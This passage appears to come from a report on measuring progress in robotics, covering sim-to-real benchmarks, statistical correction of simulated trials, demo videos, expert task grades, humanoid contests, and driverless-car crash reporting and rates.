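Nvidia's *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks. Its benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 hand-designed tabletop tasks, such as putting a particular piece of fruit in a bowl. The policies learned only from real recordings, without the simulated demonstrations that PolaRiS needed, and attempted each task ten times. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 28.0% of attempts, followed by π0-FAST at 15.5%, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 at 7.2%, π0 at 5.0% and PaliGemma at 3.4%. With vaguer instructions, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%.

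Yang and colleagues compared these scores with RoboArena's ratings from real robots. RoboArena had rated four of the policies, and RoboLab ranked them in the same order, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. The Pearson correlation was 0.68, but with only four policies the true correlation could be very different, and there is little reason to expect a linear relationship between a success rate and a chess-style rating. The four policies were again π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma, so this is largely a second test of the models that PolaRiS used. The comparison did not include GR00T N1.6, the only policy from another developer.

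Yang et al. and Jain et al. both acknowledge that their tasks involve mostly rigid objects, so their results provide little evidence on whether simulation can rank policies for handling laundry, cables or food.

### A correlation across tasks

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, describes a newer and larger benchmark with 44 tasks in ten categories, including memory, tool use and handling moving objects. The company tuned its simulated arms until they followed real ones to within millimetres, and it reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results.

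The 0.84 correlation means something different from PolaRiS's 0.9 because X Square Robot calculated it from the simulated and real scores of a single policy, its own Wall-OSS-0.5, on eight tasks. It shows that tasks that were hard for this policy in reality were usually also hard for it in simulation, but not that the simulator would correctly rank two policies. If the simulator gave a second, much better policy exactly the same scores, the correlation for the first policy would still be 0.84.

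The 0.84 correlation is for the progress score. The correlation for success rates was lower, at 0.74. With eight tasks, the 95% intervals are about 0.33 to 0.97 for the progress score and 0.07 to 0.95 for success rates.

X Square Robot's more detailed results show where the simulator fails. On five ordinary tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress. On three tasks that need precision, the simulated robot did far worse than the real one. It never put a pair of glasses on a shelf, which the real robot did 70% of the time. In simulation, a failed attempt could fold the glasses' legs, and the policy could not recover.

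Similar success rates in simulation and reality could hide different behaviour. The real robot put a spoon in a bowl every time, and the simulated one did so 80% of the time. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one struggled in nearly every trial and needed about ten tries in the example that X Square Robot describes. With a shorter time limit, the simulated robot's success rate would have been much lower.

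### What a high simulated score can hide

The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey of AI, contrasts high scores on RLBench, a simulated benchmark, with a success rate of about 12% on household tasks. This contrast would measure the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance between simulation and the real world, only if the same policies had attempted the same tasks in both settings. The household score may come from simulation too, since researchers also test household tasks that way, for example with BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 everyday activities.

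Two simulated benchmarks can also disagree with each other by that much. In LIBERO, one of the most common tests for vision-language-action models, policies train on simulated demonstrations of the tasks and are then tested on nearly the same scenes. Jain and colleagues trained their policies on LIBERO for 50,000 steps and ran 4,500 trials of each. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. On RoboLab, which is also simulated but uses unfamiliar tasks, π0.5 scored 28%.

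X2Real shows the same effect within a single benchmark. The best policy, an unreleased X Square Robot model, succeeded 53.9% of the time under conditions similar to its training and 34.3% when the objects, lighting or instructions changed. When the task was putting a cup on a plate, its success rate fell from 90% to zero.

High simulated scores may therefore show only that a policy was trained on the test. A monitor that sees a score rise from 50% to 90% on an old simulated benchmark should first find out whether developers trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations. Scores on the newer benchmarks still have much room to rise, but developers can now train on X2Real's demonstrations too. X Square Robot plans to keep generating new scenes to prevent memorisation.

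### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

Testers don't have to choose between many simulated trials and a few real ones. Suppose that they run n real trials, then simulate the same n starting scenes, and then simulate N further scenes of the same kind. They can estimate the real success rate with

estimate = (average of the n real results) + λ × (average of the N extra simulated results − average of the n matching simulated results).

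The second part corrects for luck in the choice of scenes. If the simulated robot scored lower on the n scenes than on the N others, the n scenes were probably harder for the real robot too, so the formula raises its score. Statisticians call this a control variate. The two simulated averages have the same expected value, so for any λ fixed in advance the correction is zero on average, and even a badly biased simulator can't bias the estimate.

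A bad simulator can still make the estimate noisier. Let ρ be the correlation between the real and the simulated result of the same scene, and let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. The best choice of λ is

λ = ρ × (σ_R / σ_S) × N / (N + n),

and the variance of the estimate is then

(σ_R² / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)).

The first factor is the variance from the real trials alone, so the second shows what the simulation adds. If ρ is zero, so is λ, and the tester is left with the plain real average. If the tester instead sets λ to 1, which amounts to adding the full correction, the variance falls only if

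ρ > (σ_S / (2σ_R)) × (1 + n / N).

With equal standard deviations and many simulated trials, ρ has to be above one half.

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials and in 20 of the 50 matching simulated ones. In 18 scenes it succeeds in both, in 12 only in reality, in two only in simulation, and in 18 in neither. This gives a ρ of 0.5. If it then succeeds in 46% of 1,000 further simulated trials, λ is about 0.48 and the estimate is 60% + 0.48 × (46% − 40%), or about 63%. The variance falls by 24%, as if the testers had run 66 real trials instead of 50. If ρ were 0.8, the 50 real trials would be worth about 128. (Calculating λ from the same 50 trials adds a small bias, which testers can avoid by using earlier data.)

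Showing that a policy with a 60% success rate is better than one with a 50% success rate takes about 390 real trials of each. With unlimited simulation, this would drop to about 290 if the correlation (ρ) between simulated and real outcomes were 0.5, and to about 140 if it were 0.8. These are meaningful reductions, but simulation would still be far from replacing real trials.

The necessary ρ also differs from the correlations (r) that PolaRiS, RoboLab and X2Real report, which compare averages over many trials. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate without predicting which scenes the policy succeeds in. Its r would be 1, but ρ could be close to zero, in which case the correction would barely help. Testers have to measure ρ themselves by simulating the exact scenes they ran on the real robot.

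### Whether a correlation holds for a new kind of policy

Monitors are most interested in policies unlike their predecessors, but no one has checked the simulator against such policies. In the five-policy example, suppose testers had checked both simulators on A to D only. Simulator 2 would have looked better than Simulator 1, with an r of 0.997 against 0.96 and no ranking mistakes. The next policy, E, is built in a new way that happens to make it sensitive to simulated images. It succeeds 80% of the time on a real robot but 30% of the time in Simulator 2, so a monitor that relied on Simulator 2 would miss the largest advance in the series.

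Zhou and colleagues retested SIMPLER for *AutoEval* with six policies, most of which were not in the original study. SIMPLER predicted some results well, such as those for opening a drawer. But in simulation, Open-π0, an open-source copy of π0, did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink, while it often succeeded on the real robot. Zhou and colleagues had reused SIMPLER's original sink scene, so a poor copy of it can't explain the mismatch. They concluded that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. They had a competing method to promote, but two of them, Pertsch and Levine, had also helped create SIMPLER.

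The paper's competing method uses a real robot that resets its own scene. Its results matched human-run tests much more closely than SIMPLER's did, with an average r of 0.94 and an MMRV of 0.015. Because the physics and images are real, it avoids the problem of new policies.

General-purpose AI models are now the clearest case of a new kind of policy. X Square Robot let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated arms in X2Real under changed conditions, and Astra succeeded 36.2% of the time, against 34.3% for the company's best robot model. With 440 attempts by Astra, this difference could easily be chance. Astra did much better on tasks that need fine manipulation, with 38% against 16%. But X2Real's simulator departed most from reality on precision, and X Square Robot's only real-robot check used a different model. The result may reflect new ability or an artifact of the simulator. PolaRiS can't determine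 which, because its method requires extra training that a tester can't give a closed model like Astra.

Simulation may underestimate or overestimate a policy's real performance, depending on how developers trained it. Policies trained on real recordings tend to do worse in simulation, as Open-π0 and Wall-OSS-0.5 did, so a monitor could miss real progress. Policies trained in simulation may do better there than on real robots, which would produce false alarms. Li and colleagues cite navigation research in which policies exploited flaws in the simulator, and a robot arm could likewise learn a grasp that works only with simulated friction. X Square Robot checked its simulator with a policy trained only on real data, but it fine-tuned the four robot models in its main ranking on simulated demonstrations, so the check doesn't quite apply to the ranking.

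A monitor can guard against both errors with a few real trials, which are enough to reveal a large error. In the example, policies A to D had real success rates 5 to 10 points higher than in Simulator 2, so E's simulated rate of 30% suggests a real rate of about 40%. A policy with that rate would succeed in 16 or more of 20 independent trials only about once in 3,000 tests. If E does so, the monitor will have learned in less than two hours of robot time that the simulator can't be trusted for this policy. The monitor should spread the trials over several tasks, including at least one with a soft object and one that needs precision.

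## What demonstrations and expert grading show

Running even a few real trials requires access to the robot, and robot companies usually give outsiders only videos. A video is the earliest public evidence of many new skills, and sometimes the only evidence, so monitors need to know how much they can conclude from one.

### What a video leaves out

In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab. According to Understanding AI, it is fairly clear that people were controlling them remotely. The hardware was good enough for a bartender's job, but the software was not. Viewers can't easily spot teleoperation because the robot's arm and hand look the same whether a person or software is controlling them.

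Speed is also hard to judge from videos. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that companies often speed up videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by as much as ten times. Skild AI, a robotics startup, varied the playback speed in its video of a robot putting earphones into their charging case, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person.

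A short clip also doesn't show how many attempts were made. A policy that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and the company can publish only that success. Even a success on the only attempt would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Twenty successes in a row, with no failures left out, would rule out rates below 86%.

A robot in a demonstration video may have trained on the same objects it handles in the video. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks.

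People may do part of the work in a demonstration, either off camera or on it. In videos of Zippy, a pair of robot arms that cooks, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position, but a person put in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Other videos show only part of a task. Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but it did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, close the bag or carry it outside.

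Anyone watching a new video can check for these gaps by asking:

- Did the robot act on its own throughout, or did a person steer it or stand ready to take over?
- Is the film uncut and at normal speed? (Falling water or a person in the background can give speeded-up footage away.)
- How many attempts did the company make, and did it choose which one to show after seeing the results?
- Had the robot trained on these objects or in this room?
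- What did people prepare, hold, correct or put back?
- Which steps of the whole job are missing?
- How long did the robot work before it needed help?
- How long does a person take to do the same thing?
- Did anyone outside the company choose the objects or watch the attempts?

Figure, an American humanoid maker, answered several of these questions with an hour of uncut film of a robot sorting packages. The robot handled more than 95% of them correctly and took about four times as long as an average person. The film did not show whether the robot could handle other types of package. Viewers shouldn't assume the favourable answer when a company leaves a question open, though the company isn't necessarily hiding something.

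### Epoch AI's grades for 14 tasks

Rivière, a professional forecaster, and Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, defined 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape and judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They excluded robots that follow a script or a remote operator. They placed each task on a five-level scale.

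| Level | Meaning | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | Sort packages; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
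| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real places, within a limited area or role | Transport a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; manoeuvre underwater |

The PC task requires a robot to connect at least three types of cable so that the computer starts and works normally. No robot had attempted the whole task. In easier settings, one research system plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each time, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. The sockets were easy to reach in both settings, whereas inside a PC case the robot has to route cables through narrow gaps with a poor view.

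Furniture assembly got the lowest grade because no robot had shown that it could use the tools or handle parts of different shapes. Package sorting got the middle grade because Figure's video seemed good enough to justify a trial in a real warehouse.

Laundry folding is at the same level. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots already fold towels for commercial laundries, but no company had commercially deployed a robot that folds the full range of ordinary clothes.

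The grades depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. Companies had shown more cooking than furniture assembly, but cooking got the lowest grade because its definition also requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. With an easier definition, cooking might have moved up a level.

The top two levels measure commercial use as much as skill. If Figure's robot improved from 95% to 99.9%, package sorting could stay at "Validated in lab" until someone used the robot commercially.

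Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they do not consider speed the main obstacle, arguing that a robot makes up for it by working 20 hours a day. In a workplace, the longer day makes up for only part of the difference at those speeds. A robot has to work at 40% of human speed or more to do in 20 hours what a person does in eight, and one that is three times slower reaches only about 33%. Figure's robot, at a quarter of human speed, would do about five hours' worth of human work in a 20-hour day. The argument is stronger for homes, where the owner can do something else while the robot folds laundry.

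### Whether skills carry over to new places and objects

Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck between demonstrations and useful robots. Most demonstrations involve a robot that the company has fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless a company has explicitly shown it.

The best evidence for transfer to new settings comes from laundry and tidying. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 new items in a home it had never seen. Another, π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes and then tidied unfamiliar ones almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, but it often failed on the first try.

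Robots seem to handle a new room more easily than a new kind of object. Pete Florence, chief executive of the startup Generalist, told Understanding AI that his company has basically solved the problem of new backgrounds. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist's robot put a phone into its box and took it out again, and the company said it had done no training in the exhibition hall. As an example of what remains hard, Florence said that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not manage one with buckles.

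Even a familiar object can be in an unfamiliar state. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested kitchen robots on a nearly full dishwasher after training on a nearly empty one, or on dried food after training on fresh. A warehouse operator can avoid many such surprises by controlling what the robot encounters, but households buy new pans and move furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time.

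The amount of retraining a robot needs for each new item could serve as a measure of transfer. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the robot company Galbot has to train its robot on every new product, which it says takes five minutes. A later model that needed no such training would be clear progress, even if its success rate stayed the same. By August 2026, two startups claimed that their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration.

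### Repeating the grading every year

Rivière and Denain relied on public evidence and interviews with roboticists. Much of the evidence consists of companies' own claims, which no outsider has checked. For underwater robots, they found no official reliability figures and inferred from years of commercial use that reliability must be well above 99%.

Grades based on public evidence can be too high because companies publish their best results, or too low because companies get no credit for work they keep secret. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Three weeks after the assessment appeared, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that it says allows complex tasks longer than ten minutes.

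To make the grades comparable from year to year, Epoch AI or another monitor would have to keep the 14 definitions word for word, including the time limits and transfer requirements. At least two people should grade each task separately. They should also regrade the previous year's evidence, without seeing the old grades, to check whether their standards have changed.

Without these checks, small changes in the grades would mean little. If two graders differ by one level on one task in five, about three of the 14 grades could change from one year to the next just because a different person did the grading. The monitor should therefore also record the success rate, speed and amount of retraining behind each grade. Where a grade depends on a single company's video, the monitor could ask for an uncut run with objects that the graders bring.

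### The Humanoid Olympics

Another way to track progress is to publish a list of unsolved tasks and wait for someone to solve them. Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, did this in September 2025 with *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. The World Humanoid Robot Games, a Beijing contest that included robot kickboxing, had disappointed him because he thought people mostly wanted robots to do their chores. He set 15 tasks in five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and filmed himself doing them.

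Holson chose tasks he thought would defeat the usual method of training on teleoperated demonstrations. Robots trained this way generally had no sense of touch or of force at the wrist, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and were accurate to about one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, but he expected peanut butter to require a sense of force and a key to require far more precision. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

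He expected some bronze tasks to fall within a month or two and silver and gold ones over the next six months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. In his original post, however, he put one gold task, hanging up and buttoning a dress shirt, three to ten years away. By mid-October, IHMC Robotics had won the first medal with a robot that took 18 seconds to go through a door with a round knob.

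On December 22, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done most of the list. Sources disagree on whether it completed 10 or 11 tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) settles the count at 10:

- one door task
- two laundry tasks, including turning a sock inside out
- all three tool tasks: cleaning a window, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key
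- picking up mock dog mess with a bag
- all three wet tasks, including washing a greasy pan

For the eleventh, the robot peeled an orange with a metal tool. Holson had ruled out tools, so the company does not count it.

One of the ten involved a concession. Holson wanted the key dropped into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had the robot pick it up from a table. Holson still lists a stricter, one-handed version as unclaimed. Counting IHMC's door and a pair of socks rolled up by a Sunday Robotics robot, robots had completed 12 of the 15 tasks.

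Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through each task. They were four to ten times slower than a person on almost all the tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of demonstrations, and the sock task took 176 successful examples. The company started from a version of its π0.6 model, which had already been trained on a wide range of robot data. An ordinary vision and language model, fine-tuned instead, never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The company made this comparison itself, but the gap is very large.

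Holson had been wrong about what the tasks required. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying that the company solved them with only cameras and simple pincer grippers. He thinks a wrist camera lets the robot estimate forces from how things bend. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera can show the knife flexing and the bread squashing.

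### What the medals measured

A medal requires only one filmed success, and a robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The date of a medal therefore shows roughly when a task became possible, though it may be later if nobody tried the task right away. Physical Intelligence says the work was not a focused research project and consisted mostly of collecting data, so its model may have been capable of these tasks before anyone attempted them.

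The medals are also a poor guide to difficulty. Physical Intelligence considers the silver-medal sandwich task harder than the gold-medal key task. Its robot won gold for pulling open a self-closing door and going through it, but as of January no one had yet won the silver medal for pushing one open.

Seven weeks after the announcement, Rivière and Denain placed the precise insertion of small objects, including the use of a key, at the second-lowest of their five levels. They judged the key robot about five times slower than a person and saw no evidence that it could open other locks. Holson's contest shows that a robot can do something under favourable conditions, while their scale comes closer to measuring whether anyone could use it.

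A reader of Holson's newsletter objected that, with enough good demonstrations, developers can train a robot to do almost any fixed task. The objection also applies to RoboChallenge's tasks. Holson told Scientific American that the results might not hold up with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data. By that estimate, a skill that took eight hours of demonstrations would need about 80 hours for one such step and 800 for two.

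The results did shorten his forecast for home robots, from at least 15 years to at least six. He had not expected a robot to do useful work in a human space so soon, even as a demonstration, but he still expects reliability and safety to take years.

### The second set of tasks

In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. It again has 15 tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, throwing a yo-yo, putting on a duvet cover, and sorting a poker hand while holding the cards. He dropped the ban on sped-up video because he had given up on getting companies to comply.

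In early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Robots had completed most of the original list in less than four months. The new tasks are probably much harder, since several require fast movement or fine finger control. But companies may also have lost interest, because a second win would bring less publicity.

Developers kept working on the original list. In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also claimed to be 25% faster with the key and 30% faster with the sock, which it learned from 32% fewer training examples. If the company's own figures are right, robots became faster at the same tasks in under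 four months and needed fewer examples to learn at least one of them, while the harder tasks remained unsolved.

### Running records and useful hands

Progress in athletics has been much easier to see. The World Humanoid Robot Games grew from about 500 robots in 26 events in 2025 to more than 2,000 in 51 events in 2026, according to Open Magazine's *The Robot Olympics* (2026). In a 2026 qualifying race, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, less than half the previous year's best time. It improved to 8.64 seconds in the final, Live Science (2026) reports. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58. The same robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record.

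A sprint tests little besides forward speed. One robot ran into the barrier at the end of the 100-metre final and caught fire (OPB, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). Longer races can depend on human help. In April 2026, a robot called Lightning ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, but it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers (Scientific American, *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026).

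The robots did worse in the Games' practical events. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that they struggled with tasks such as hammering nails, also on Holson's harder list. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people who see a robot perform one feat wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

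These results suggest that only some skills improve together. Running and dancing have advanced over the same period. At China's Spring Festival gala, humanoids walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs in 2025 and did backflips in 2026. Running and dancing both rely on strong motors and good balance, so a new sprint record is probably some evidence of a robot's ability to jump or dance.

Another group consists of short handling tasks that a robot can do slowly by watching its own gripper. Physical Intelligence used one model and one training method for tasks ranging from cleaning windows to turning socks inside out, so a better general model could improve many of these skills at once. But the evidence comes mainly from this one company, and robots may have first managed these tasks at around the same time partly because the company attempted them all in the same few months.

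Robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain placed all three of their navigation tasks at the pilot or production level, but only one of the 11 other tasks. An error of ten centimetres that is acceptable when a robot crosses a room would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Fast handling, fine finger work and jobs that take hours have lagged. Improvement in one group of tasks is weak evidence of improvement in another, so anyone monitoring progress needs at least one regular measurement in each group.

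The Games may become more useful for measuring progress. The 2027 edition will put more emphasis on household work, including cooking complex dishes and ironing clothes, according to Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026). If the organisers kept the dishes and garments the same every year and published the failures as well as the winning times, they would have a yearly record of how well robots handle objects.

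## What deployed machines reveal, with self-driving cars as the comparison

A robot in daily use can provide a much longer record of its performance than a contest or a video can. Driverless cars have the fullest public record of this kind, because American regulators require companies to report crashes and other failures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes the distance its cars travel.

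### What driverless-car companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. road-safety regulator, collects crash reports nationwide. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its automated system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days if someone was killed or taken to the hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing.

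Driverless-car companies must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something, so a light bump from the car behind often goes unreported.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer. NHTSA also doesn't ask how far each fleet drove, so a doubling of reported crashes could mean that the cars are driving worse or that there are twice as many of them. The reporting duty ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

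California adds its own permits. A company tests cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to carry the public. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and a heavy truck 500,000. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the final application must include the miles driven in testing and the past year's crashes and hard braking. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

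For years, California's best-known measure was the disengagement, which mostly meant a safety driver taking control because of a fault or a danger. The DMV replaced it in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report:

- miles driven, for both test cars and cars in public service
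- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on site or remotely
- system failures that force a test driver to take over
- hard braking by test cars on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more
- crashes, in the federal format, even if NHTSA stops collecting them

Hard braking matters because 58% of the driverless-car crashes that companies reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

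### From crashes and miles to a rate

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its published comparisons imply about 183 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, or 3.77 per million miles.

Luck affects such counts. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, and the average number over a given distance is λ, the chance of exactly k crashes is

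P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

Waymo uses the Poisson distribution to calculate a 95% interval. The lower end is an average of about 157 crashes, at which 183 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is an average of about 212, at which 183 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the miles driven gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles.

Waymo's figures imply only three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against about 58 for human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction, but the interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

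Crash rates for human drivers and driverless fleets have to count the same thing. In 2022, Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. If it were compared with the crash rate instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often.

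### Why rare events need millions of miles

Three thousand robot trials without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, a self-driving fleet that has not crashed must drive three times the average distance between human crashes to show, with the same confidence, that it crashes less often than people do.

Most fleets will have some crashes, and their advantage over people may be small. Suppose that a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs roughly

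miles = (1.96 + 0.84 × √0.8)² / (0.2² × human rate),

which is the distance over which human drivers would have about 184 crashes.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Miles needed with no crash | Miles needed to detect a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million | 49 million |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million | 114 million |
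| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million | 875 million |
| Death | about 0.0125 | – | 240 million | 15 billion |

The first three rows use Waymo's own rates. The last uses a rough national rate, based on about 40,000 road deaths and 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year. Waymo's whole record would be just long enough to show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than average, but only if nobody had died. Detecting a 20% improvement would take more than 50 times as many miles.

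California's 50,000 test miles are far too few to measure the rate of injury crashes. A driverless car that caused injury crashes five times as often as people do would have about a 39% chance of covering that distance without one. Regulators also need to track more frequent events, such as hard braking and system failures.

### Weak points in the record

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and injury rates vary by city. The human rate it uses for comparison is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a change in the mix of cities can change the average injury rate even if no car drives differently. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. But the human figures exclude freeways, the adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and the cities get little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted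 drivers, so a car with a lower rate may still drive less safely than a careful person.

The comparison also changes over time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, writing for Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the cars' first 7.14 million miles, against a human rate of 2.80. Both rates have since risen, Waymo's to 0.67. The earlier Waymo rate came from only about three crashes, with an interval from roughly 0.09 to 1.2, so the increase doesn't show that its cars became worse. Waymo (2025) publishes a log of changes in its data and methods, which lets outsiders check what caused a shift.

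One adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. If the adjustment simply divides by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate is about 2.6 and the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion holds without the adjustment.

Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

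NHTSA also changed its reporting rules in 2025, adding the $1,000 threshold, so a later fall in total reported crashes may reflect the new rule. Companies also no longer appear to have to report a light rear-end collision that causes a minor injury if the injured person doesn't go to hospital, which could lower injury counts slightly. NHTSA also found that companies had filed some driver-assistance systems as driverless and some driverless systems as driver assistance, and it is working with them to correct the data.

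Disengagements were a worse measure of skill. A cautious safety driver takes over from the software more often than a relaxed one, and a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars in public service, so the data left out the most mature systems. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the last full year of reports, and the reports were never meant for comparing companies.

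The new measures also have gaps. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars eventually completed their trips. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car, so many of these stops might not have counted. A remote assistant who advises a car without steering it doesn't trigger a report either, and California's list doesn't include how often assistants help.

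Regulators also depend on companies to be honest. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. When police now issue a notice for a driverless car's traffic violation, the manufacturer has to forward it to the DMV.

### The same record for other robots

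Laundries and warehouses that use robots could keep a similar record. Suppose a towel-folding robot works 400 hours in a month and folds 20,000 towels. Staff intervene 100 times, and a remote operator steers it for 12 hours. That is 0.25 interventions per hour (95% interval 0.20 to 0.30), or one per 200 towels.

A month is therefore long enough to measure interventions fairly well, but not injuries. If nobody is hurt in 400 hours, the operator can rule out only rates above about one injury per 133 hours. To show that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 100,000 hours, the operator would need 300,000 injury-free hours, or 750 robots working for a month.

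All of these numbers have to appear together. If interventions fell to 50 the next month but remote steering rose to 40 hours, the robot would probably have become less autonomous. Interventions per hour also fall if the robot works more slowly, so the number of towels matters. The record also has to include what the robot handled, because a manager who sees the robot improve may give it harder work, such as fitted sheets, and the intervention rate could then stay the same while the robot's skill rises.

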